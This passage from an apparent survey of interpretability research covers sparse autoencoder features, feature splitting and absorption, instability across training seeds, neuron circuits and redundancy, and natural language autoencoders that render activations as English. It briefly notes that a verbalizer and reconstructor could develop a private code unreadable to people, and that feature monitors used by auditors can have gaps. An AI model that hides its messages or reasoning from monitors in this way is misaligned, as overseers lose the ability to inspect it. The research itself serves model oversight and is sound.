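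Bricken and colleagues don't regard this as a failure. They suggest that the model has very fine features, many of which lie close together, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster. The finer features also have different effects. In the small dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical text makes the model more likely to predict general words such as "denominator" and "remainder". One of the finer features that replace it in a larger dictionary, for "the" in machine learning text, makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely.

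This is a reasonable account of why a coarse dictionary can still be useful. It also implies that nobody has yet found the units, and it is unclear where the splitting would stop. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention earlier work in which a second SAE split the first one's features into more specific ones.

They also describe a problem called absorption. For example, a general feature for words that start with L may fail to fire on the token "lion" when there is also a specific feature for that token.

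The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "lion" activates two perpendicular directions with a strength of 1 each, one for the initial L and one for lions. If each direction has its own feature, the activations add up to 2. A single feature that points halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The SAE can therefore reduce the penalty by including the L direction in the "lion" feature, so the general feature for an initial L no longer activates on that word.

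The label "starts with L" would then fit nearly every word the feature fires on, but it would be wrong about a few words that nobody could guess from the label. An auditor who monitors a feature to detect dangerous requests would worry about this kind of gap.

Bricken and colleagues found something similar in the Arabic feature, which misses the prefix "al-". A second Arabic feature fires in exactly those places, so the information is still in the code, but a reader has to consider both features to find it. Paulo and Belrose saw no sign of absorption in their SAEs for MLP layers. They caution that the existing test may not suit such SAEs, since researchers have mostly used it on the residual stream.

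### Different seeds, different dictionaries

SAE training starts from random weights, which are set by a seed. If the model has a definite set of features and the SAE finds them, training with a different seed should lead to the same set.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the 32,768 features of one with those of the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the directions. Only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others.

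Some of these orphans have good descriptions. One feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 in a detection test. The other SAE had no similar feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

How bad this is depends on the SAE's design and training. Larger dictionaries and larger values of $k$ reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with the older penalty were more consistent than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used the older design with smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% of features in common.

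*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed defence. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, again changing only the seed, and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models and layers differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions.

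The unstable features have less effect on the model. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate for this lower rate, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features also tend to concern spelling, and 39% contain the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

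Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features point in different directions from run to run but together fill much the same subspace. A subspace is a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions, and many different sets of axes can describe the same one. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Different SAEs almost always recovered the other 80 features, but a typical feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

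This is good evidence that most of what an SAE finds is present in the activations, but it doesn't show that every individual feature is the right unit. When training runs with different seeds find the same plane but different axes within it, the plane is a better candidate for the unit, because a description of one axis describes something that depends on the seed. The researchers say they haven't shown that all unstable features arise this way.

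In a single SAE, greater stability also comes with less accurate reconstruction. The older design had almost no unstable features (0.3%), but it accounted for 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main TopK design. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of TopK features were still unstable. Combining the most stable features from several runs into one dictionary improved stability with little loss in reconstruction.

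### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on randomised Pythia models often get description scores close to those for trained models. The scores do reflect some structure, because they fell to near chance in a control where each token received fresh random noise instead of a consistent vector. Heap and colleagues suggest that this structure may come from the text itself, because each word is absent from most text and a random network preserves this sparseness, which an SAE can then find.

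The range of tokens that features respond to does separate random networks from trained ones. Features in random networks mostly respond to one token or a few, and they are no more abstract in deep layers than in shallow ones. In trained networks, features respond to a wider range of tokens as the layers get deeper. Heap and colleagues question the use of the average description score as evidence, but they explicitly don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

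Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They considered the best evidence that features belong to the model to be their effect on its output, since the SAE trains only on activations, not on their later effects. If a feature fires on Arabic and also makes the model more likely to output Arabic characters, that effect can't be an artefact of the training text.

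Another check is whether a feature is stable, meaning that it recurs across seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment with a random GPT-2, the large group of stable features disappeared, although the descriptions could still score highly. A feature that recurs across seeds is therefore better supported than one that only has a convincing label.

### What the dictionary leaves out

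If features are the model's units, all of them together should do the layer's work. Bricken and colleagues tested this by replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. Let $L_0$ be the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss with the activations set to zero. The share of the layer's contribution that the features recover is

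$$1-\frac{L_{\text{SAE}}-L_0}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_0}.$$

It was 79% for the dictionary of 4,096 features. A dictionary of 131,072 features reached 94.5%, but it had 256 features for every neuron in the layer.

Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail, in which each further gain requires more features than the last. They also warn against taking the percentages too literally. An average over ordinary text is a poor measure of rare behaviour. A model could use the missing part for something rare but very important, so an auditor can't assume that the last 5% is noise.

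### The labels are still in English

All these figures concern the features' exact activations. Nobody reads thousands of activations directly, so people rely on a label for each feature. Language models write most of these labels from the examples that activate the feature most strongly, as GPT-4 did for neurons.

Bricken and colleagues considered testing the whole explanation at once by replacing each feature's activations with the activations a model predicts from its label. They estimated this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices for 100,000 features on one 4,096-token text. Without such a test, we can't tell how much the labels recover, and it could be far less than the 94.5% of a layer's contribution that the dictionary recovers.

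Labels for learned features can be too narrow, just as labels for neurons can. *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions* describes a feature in GPT-2 small whose 20 top examples all contain "love", and GPT-4 labelled it accordingly. Replacing "love" with "hate" still activates the feature, while replacing it with "like" doesn't. Huang and colleagues found the same mistake in GPT-2 XL, where a neuron labelled as responding to "below" also fired on "above". In both cases, the examples given to the explainer showed only one of the two opposites.

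*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists further complaints from earlier work that labels for SAE features can be too broad, leave out a feature's effect on the output, or fail to distinguish it from similar features. The quality of published labels varied so much that the researchers had to filter them before using them to train a verbalizer, a kind of model covered in a later section.

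A feature's English label still gives some evidence of whether the feature is stable. From the label alone, GPT-5 distinguished Gerasimov and colleagues' stable features from the unstable ones with an accuracy of 0.88. But labels that mention substrings and punctuation indicate instability only on average, and the Supreme Court feature shows that a feature with a precise label may not reappear in the next training run.

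### Subspaces found by their effects

Researchers can start with a description and search for a unit that fits it, instead of finding a unit first and then describing it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) do this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, using a method they call distributed alignment search. They start with a small algorithm that might explain how the model solves a task, written as steps with named intermediate values, such as "are these two objects the same?". They then test whether some subspace of the model's activations plays the role of one of these values.

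The method extends the interchange interventions that Huang and colleagues used on neurons. Suppose the model represents property A as the vector (1, 1) and property B as (1, −1). The base text has only B and the source text has only A. We want to add A from the source without changing B, so the result should be (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0).

| What we copy from the source | Result | Properties now present |
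|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, −1) | B, as before |
| Second coordinate | (1, 1) | A only |
| Sum of the coordinates, keeping their difference | (2, 0) | A and B |

Copying the sum of the two coordinates works, though copying either one alone does not. In a real model nobody knows which combination to copy, so the search learns a rotation of the vector. It swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two texts, compares the model's answer with the one the algorithm predicts, and adjusts the rotation so that the two answers match more often. The model's weights stay fixed. Geiger and colleagues used this method to find structure that searches restricted to sets of neurons had missed.

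The causal evidence for such a subspace is stronger than for an SAE feature, because the search selects it for its effect on the output. The step of the algorithm it stands for also describes it more exactly than an English label would. But researchers have to think of the algorithm first, so the method can't list everything in a layer. The search may also create the agreement between network and algorithm that it is meant to detect.

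Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) pursue this objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* by replacing the rotation with an arbitrary nonlinear map. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a map can match any network to any algorithm. This is possible because different inputs usually produce different activations. A flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's intermediate value even if the network doesn't, and produce whatever activation leads to the desired answer.

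They showed this with randomly initialised language models on a task where the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to answer "Mary". An untrained model can't do this, but their maps still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

The theorem doesn't apply to rotations, which are far less flexible, so it doesn't refute Geiger and colleagues' results. It does mean that those results depend on the same assumption as SAEs, that the model stores its variables along straight directions. A rotation will miss any variable with a more complicated form, and a more powerful search might find such variables whether they exist or not. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model would at least show how much agreement the search can produce when the model has learned nothing.

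## Groups of neurons reconsidered

Researchers turned to learned features because neurons looked like the wrong units. In 2026, closer comparisons suggested that they had underrated neurons. The new studies show that when a model does something specific, a small group of neurons often accounts for much of what its MLP layers contribute, and that this group can be as small as the set of learned features needed for the same behavior. They don't show that each neuron has one meaning.

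Neurons had looked worse than SAE features partly because earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output instead of the neurons themselves. When Arora and colleagues at Transluce switched to the neurons, their circuits shrank about a hundredfold, which narrowed the gap with SAE features. They closed the rest of the gap by using a better method for finding the neurons that matter.

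### Finding the neurons behind a prediction

The test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should score "are" above "is", and after "The parent" it should score "is" above "are". Harder sentences put a second noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". $m$ is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

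The model has about 459,000 neurons, so switching them off one at a time would take far too long. Attribution estimates all the effects together. For a sentence $x$ and its partner $x'$ with the other subject, neuron $i$ gets the score

$$\big(a_i(x)-a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}.$$

The last factor, the gradient, is the rate at which $m$ changes as the neuron's activation rises. A single backward pass through the network computes it for every neuron. If a neuron's activation is 3 on "parents" and 1 on "parent", and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the lead of "are" over "is", the neuron's score is $(3 - 1) \times 0.4 = 0.8$.

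This would be exact if the rest of the model were linear, but it isn't, so the gradient at one point can be misleading. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues used ten points and still needed somewhat more neurons than SAE features.

They then switched to relevance patching (RelP), which runs the model normally, then freezes several of the quantities that make it nonlinear, such as the attention pattern, at their values for that sentence. One backward pass through this simplified model gives the scores. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two sums, and this product needs separate treatment. If the sums are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each sum by its gradient credits each with 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to 6.

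The neurons with the highest scores form the proposed circuit $C$, which Arora and colleagues tested on the original, unsimplified model. They let only these neurons respond to the sentence and fixed all the others at their average activations. Then they did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the others alone. Write $m(C)$ and $m(\overline{C})$ for the average results, $m(M)$ for the intact model, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with every neuron fixed. Then

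$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the intact model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, and the model with every neuron fixed scores it 0.5 points above. If the circuit alone gives a gap of 3.8, its faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or 0.94. If the model without the circuit gives a gap of 0.7, completeness is 0.2/3.5, or 0.06. Completeness matters because a model may have two sets of neurons that can each produce the right verb. Either set would be faithful, but completeness would stay high because the other set would still work after the first was removed.

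With RelP, about 200 neurons, or some 0.04% of the model's total, came close to a perfect result on both measures. A circuit of SAE features needs about as many units. Using neurons also introduces no reconstruction error, an advantage that this comparison doesn't capture. An SAE never reconstructs the activations exactly, so the comparison had to include the SAE's error in the circuit as an extra unit that nobody can interpret.

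The result covers only part of the computation, because the attention layers, which carry information from the subject to the verb's position, kept working normally throughout. The sentences also came from only four templates, with 300 pairs for choosing each circuit and 40 for testing it. Nor does a list of neurons explain how they interact. When Arora and colleagues traced the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

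### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement takes one step, but a model that hasn't memorised the answer to "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" needs two, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had traced these steps in one of their own models using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

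Attribution identified 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers read the English descriptions that Transluce generated for these neurons, picked 23 that seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups that matched Anthropic's categories: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4 and looking at the model's answer. Every group except "state" could change the top prediction, and the changes fitted the labels. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. They also scaled a single "say a capital" neuron by factors from 0 to 2 across 50 such questions. On most of them, this alone could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state.

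English descriptions worked better here than in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where neurons chosen by their descriptions affected the model's answers about as little as random ones. The difference is that Arora and colleagues first used attribution to find neurons that mattered for the answer, then used descriptions to select and sort some of them. Some of the sorting would have been impossible from the descriptions alone. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has a description about words ending in "un". These placements make sense only if the reader knows that the neurons contributed to this particular answer.

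The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew which categories to expect, which makes the match with Anthropic's categories less striking. The other 234 neurons have no stated role. Some of the scaling factors are also negative, which pushes many neurons to values they may never reach in ordinary use. The single-neuron test avoids negative factors and is more convincing.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

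If neurons and learned features give circuits of similar size, the two may be partly the same thing. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) looked for transcoder features that duplicate a single neuron, although transcoders aren't trained to copy neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski count a transcoder feature as a copy of a neuron, or a "neuron feature", if its input weights and its output direction both have a cosine similarity of more than 0.6 or 0.7 with those of that neuron. They treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation, because the two signs correspond to different input directions. A neuron in current models multiplies two sums, one of which first passes through a nonlinearity. Its activation is strongly positive when both sums are large and positive, and strongly negative when the sum that passes through the nonlinearity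 is large and positive but the other is large and negative. Cammarata divides neurons the same way, into "poles".

They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Neuron features are usually a minority of the dictionary but fire more than ten times as often as the rest. In the late layers of the Gemma models, their share of the dictionary rises from 5.9% in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest, and their share of all feature activations rises from 57.9% to 82.8%. They are rare in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations rises from almost nothing in the first layers to more than half by the middle of the model.

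Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed within each pair, to see which features recur.

| Features in each dictionary | Found in both runs | Found in both and neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 (74%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

Most of the stable features in the smaller dictionaries are therefore neurons. Making the dictionary 30 times as large only about doubles the number of stable features, to roughly the number of neurons in the layer counted once per sign (20,480). But the table doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that only neuron features recur. More than half of the stable features in the largest dictionary are something else, and the paper doesn't explain what they are.

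Neuron features also account for most of the similarity between the transcoder's computation and the layer's. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the outputs of the transcoder and of the real layer respond to small changes in the input. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match, so even the full transcoder computes its outputs rather differently from the layer. The neuron features alone scored just as high, while the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05.

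The features that aren't neurons depend heavily on where training started. In one of the two designs tested, their input weights stayed close to their random starting values (median cosine similarity 0.48), while those of neuron features kept almost no similarity to theirs. When training started from the neurons' own directions, 92% of features ended up with input weights close to a neuron's (similarity above 0.5), compared with 11% from a random start, and training reached the same loss faster. So two transcoders can imitate the layer about equally well with very different features, and a good imitation is weak evidence that its features are the right units.

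### Where neurons win and where they lose

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested neurons as an alternative to transcoders. For each token, they kept only the few dozen most active neurons in a layer and set the rest to zero. This did badly by itself. They then trained a linear correction, a single matrix that multiplies the layer's pruned output, and compared the result with transcoders on two measures.

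Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much the model's next-token predictions change when the substitute replaces the real layer. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. The corrected neurons changed the predictions less than the transcoders did, and this held across models. However, the transcoders were clearly better at reproducing the layer's output vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture makes no difference to the model's behaviour.

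That is plausible, since reconstruction error counts every part of the output vector equally, whether or not later layers use it. But the comparison favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, the measure on which the neurons then did better. A standard transcoder is trained only to reproduce the layer's output. A fairer comparison would give the transcoder the same extra training.

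Neurons do worse than transcoder features on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 pairs of adjacent words. The best neuron for each pair separated texts with the pair from texts without it, scoring 0.988 on average, where a perfect detector scores 1. But the text that most activated the chosen unit contained the word pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for almost none of the neurons. The neurons respond to the pair but respond even more to something else, so an English description based on their top examples would not mention the pair.

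One reason may be that a dense model has too few neurons for each common phrase to have its own. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many more neurons but uses only some of them on any token. The neuron's top text contained the pair in 20.1% of cases in that model.

The comparison most relevant to descriptions is of how distinctive a unit's activating texts are. For their strongest activations, neurons in Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder features. They did noticeably worse when the researchers drew examples from the whole range of activations. This could explain why neurons look easy to interpret from their strong activations, while Huang and colleagues found many errors in an audit that counted every activation above zero.

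Tigges and colleagues' work on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is consistent with this. According to Shilov and colleagues, their descriptions of neurons are concise and predict strong activations, the same range in which Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons to be clean.

Some meanings are represented only by combinations of neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 become active, and all three also respond to unrelated things. Transcoder features at the same place combine two to four neurons, and some of these features respond only to red. Describing any one of the three neurons as just "red" would be inaccurate, though "red" may be a good description of the combination. Hindustan Times illustrates Neel Nanda's doubts about single neurons with the possibility that a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks, firing together, form part of a plan to take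 over the world.

### Six neurons for a vowel after "an"

Arora and colleagues chose a task and searched for the neurons involved in it. Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire instead used ten million pieces of text to look for neurons that repeatedly work together, regardless of the task.

For each text, they recorded which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had the most influence on the next-token prediction, keeping the top five in each layer. Two neurons that often appear in these lists will sometimes appear together by chance. If each is in 100,000 of ten million lists, or 1%, they should appear together in about 1% of those 100,000, or 1,000 lists. The researchers linked pairs that appeared together far more often than chance would predict. They then used a standard network-clustering algorithm to split the linked neurons into "communities" of up to 128, which can span many layers.

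One community makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Without the community, its top prediction is "crucial". Six of the community's neurons, each in a different layer between 2 and 14, are enough to study the effect. Shilov and colleagues tested them on 8,000 texts that end in the article "an", chosen without regard to whether the community affected the prediction. Throughout, they left four "always on" neurons alone because these influence a large share of all predictions.

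| Change within the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Set the six neurons to zero | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Set all neurons to zero except the four always-on ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four always-on ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The six layers have 86,016 neurons, and keeping just ten nearly preserves the prediction. Removing the six neurons disrupted the prediction more, measured by KL divergence, than removing almost all the neurons, so those left behind in the first row may be pushing the prediction the wrong way. For some texts, the prediction hardly changed. In set phrases such as "to give you an example", the model apparently has other ways to find the next word.

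"Promotes words that start with a vowel after 'an'" is also a good English description by the standards of Huang and colleagues' audit. Of the 20,339 texts on which the full community passed the causal tests, 99.7% end in the article "an". The sample of 8,000 shows that the six neurons matter on most texts ending in "an". Here the unit is a group, the description covers both when the group acts and what it does, and an experiment supports both parts.

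However, no single member is essential. Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 texts where the community passed the tests. They set every other neuron in the six layers to zero, except the always-on neurons. The table lists some of the results, with each neuron named by its layer.

| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
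| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 alone produces most of the group's effect, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing, because the others make up for it. A researcher who removed the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of the six matters. Such redundancy could explain why Huang and colleagues found no single neuron whose swap changed GPT-2 XL's answers as predicted. Shilov and colleagues compare this redundancy to voting, with unequal votes that can partly replace each other.

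Other communities depend heavily on one neuron. One community of seven neurons copies a name from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing just one of the seven, a neuron in layer 23, raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Researchers therefore have to test each community to learn whether it has such a neuron.

### One text in ten

The "an" community is one of thousands. Shilov and colleagues measured how much of the model's behaviour these groups account for on millions of new texts. A text counts as "explained" if some group passes three tests within the same set of layers:

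- Setting the group's neurons in those layers to zero changes the prediction substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7).
- Setting all the neurons in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones, also changes it by at least that much. This stops a group from passing in layers that don't matter for the text.
- Keeping the group and the always-on neurons while setting the others to zero changes it little (0.2 at most).

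| Largest group allowed | Layers the group must explain | Share of texts |
|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | at least 1 | 10.3% |
| 128 neurons | at least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 neurons | at least 12 | 3.3% |
| 16 neurons | at least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | at least 8 | 2.5% |

The 10.3% means that for one text in ten, a small group can stand in for the MLP neurons of at least one layer that matters to the prediction. It doesn't show that the group fully explains the prediction, because the remaining layers and all of attention run as usual. The 3.3% is a much stronger result, because the group replaces nearly all the MLP neurons in at least 12 of the model's 32 layers.

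Chance also accounts for some of the 10.3%. When the researchers shuffled neurons between communities, keeping each group's size and layers the same, the shuffled groups still explained about 3% of texts, perhaps because some groups contained a neuron that is critical by itself.

Small groups may still account for some of the remaining 90% of texts, because the search could have missed them. It assigns each neuron to only one group at a time, although a neuron may belong to several. It also looks only at the last token of each text, so in a sum such as "2+5=" it would miss the neurons that process the 2 and the 5 at earlier tokens. It may also fail to link the neurons behind a behaviour that rarely appears.

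The method mostly finds routine functions. The researchers had a language model sort the communities by function. It classified 42.3% as completing common phrases, such as "each other", and 19.5% as lowering the probability of a particular word. Only 3.7% concerned retrieving facts, copying or calculating, although these include a group of 42 neurons for multiplication. Without these neurons, the model completes "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47. Grammar made up only 2.9% of communities but 15.3% of the explained texts, since a few grammatical rules apply almost everywhere. So far, the method has found little that would help an auditor look for deception or bias.

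### Other groups with the same effect

Even if removing a group of neurons changes a model's answer, removing a different group might have the same effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a Goodfire demonstration in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons changes the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves "Scar" well ahead.

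Yavuz built similar cases in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each case uses a two-step question, like the one about Dallas, with an intermediate answer that the model can give by mistake. He selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer. Replacing the activations of randomly chosen neurons never had this effect.

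Since 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test every one. The smallest subset that changed the model's answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened more often when the model's confidence in its original answer was low, though he noticed that pattern only after looking at the data. In the other 11 cases, any two subsets that changed the answer shared at least one neuron.

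Describing such a group as "the neurons that carry Simba" can therefore mislead, because "the" suggests a fixed set, when half of the set may be enough. Part of the effect may not concern Simba, since activations copied from an unrelated question also weakened the correct answer considerably. The groups also had much smaller effects on other questions than on the ones Yavuz used to choose them.

He found a more serious pitfall with capital cities in the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But the selected neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question, and replacing them with values from a question about a different capital changed nothing. The neurons only had to be active, although the first result had made them seem to carry knowledge about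 capitals. Detecting this error requires swapping in values from other inputs, because a comparison with random neurons can't reveal it.

This is one researcher's preprint about small models, but the warning applies to any study that sets neurons to zero, including the one by Shilov and colleagues, who reduce the risk by leaving the always-on neurons in place. The "an" group is also unlikely to be such a case, because the full community passed the tests almost only on texts that end in "an".

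### Do the same neurons return?

Calling a circuit "the neurons for addition" implies that the model uses those neurons whenever it adds and not for everything else. Li and Subramani (2026) test these two claims separately in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* A circuit is consistent if the same units recur across examples of a task, and specific if removing it harms that task more than others.

They used six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit is the set of units selected in at least half of its examples. They did this with single neurons as the units, and again with whole MLP layers and attention heads, which are much larger. In each cell below, the first number comes from a version of integrated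 gradients and the second from RelP.

| | Neurons | Heads and whole MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 3.9% / 4.5% | 88.6% / 78.4% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's (points) | 29.4 / 26.8 | 0.7 / 5.4 |

Large components are consistent across examples of a task, but they aren't specific to it, because the model uses the same MLP layers for almost everything. Neurons are specific, since removing the neurons for addition harms addition far more than removing those for another task does. However, they vary between examples, and only about 4% of the neurons on one example's list belong to the shared circuit.

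The 4% sounds worse for neurons than it is. These models have between 229,000 and 350,000 neurons, so 10% of them is at least about 23,000, and 4% of that is still around 900 or more. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for agreement. Most neurons in a list that long may barely matter, and those could easily differ between examples. But this can't be the whole explanation, because neurons were also far less consistent than components when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%.

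The tasks also differ. All the sentences in an agreement template require the same decision, whereas two science questions may share almost nothing but their format. Shilov and colleagues avoid the problem by searching for neurons that recur. Although their groups are consistent on the texts they explain, they explain few.

Which neurons end up in a circuit also depends on the attribution method. When the two methods were applied to the same task, only 16% of the neurons that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. Descriptions of the circuit may therefore reflect the method as much as the model.

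None of this favours learned features over neurons. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and got nearly the same pattern. Removing a task's own circuit lowered the model's accuracy by an extra 28.3% of its original value with features and 29.7% with neurons. The features were only slightly more consistent from one example to the next.

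## Describing a whole activation in English

Researchers have to divide a model's activations into parts before they can explain a neuron, a learned feature or a circuit. A verbalizer is a language model trained to turn a whole activation vector into English text, so its users don't have to decide what the units are.

The most developed version is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which uses a few short passages of English in place of a sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary. Each NLA describes the residual stream activation at a single layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model, one token at a time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models and several open ones in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, an interim report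 by Chalnev, describes a closely related method developed independently.

### From activation to text and back

An NLA has two halves, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. Both start as copies of the target, the model under study.

The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt to describe a vector. That vector is the activation, which replaces the embedding of one token in the prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets of text.

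The reconstructor, a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from, estimates the activation from this text alone. It processes the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned matrix and constant vector convert its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

Write $h$ for the activation, $V$ for the verbalizer, $R$ for the reconstructor, and $z$ for a description that $V$ writes. After scaling every activation to length 1, the researchers train both halves to minimise the average reconstruction error

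$$L=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\left[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\right].$$

The verbalizer and reconstructor trained badly when they started as plain copies of the target. The verbalizer had never been given a late-layer activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both on summaries first. They cut texts off at random points, recorded the target's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each text up to the cut. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

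To produce these summaries, the researchers asked Claude which features of the text a language model would use to predict what comes next. Claude saw the text but not the activation, so anything in the summaries about what the target was "thinking" was a guess. The verbalizer learned to describe the target's thoughts from these guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

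After the warm start, training no longer uses example descriptions. The verbalizer describes an activation, the reconstructor turns the description back into a vector, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer that vector is to the original. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because words are discrete, so gradients can't pass through them. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to reconstruct activations more accurately from the descriptions.

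The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related to the activation's content. The two halves could develop a private code and reconstruct the activation perfectly. To discourage this, training includes a penalty on how far the verbalizer's word probabilities move from their values after the warm start. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended up producing garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

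### How much of the activation the text preserves

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained,

$$1-\frac{L}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

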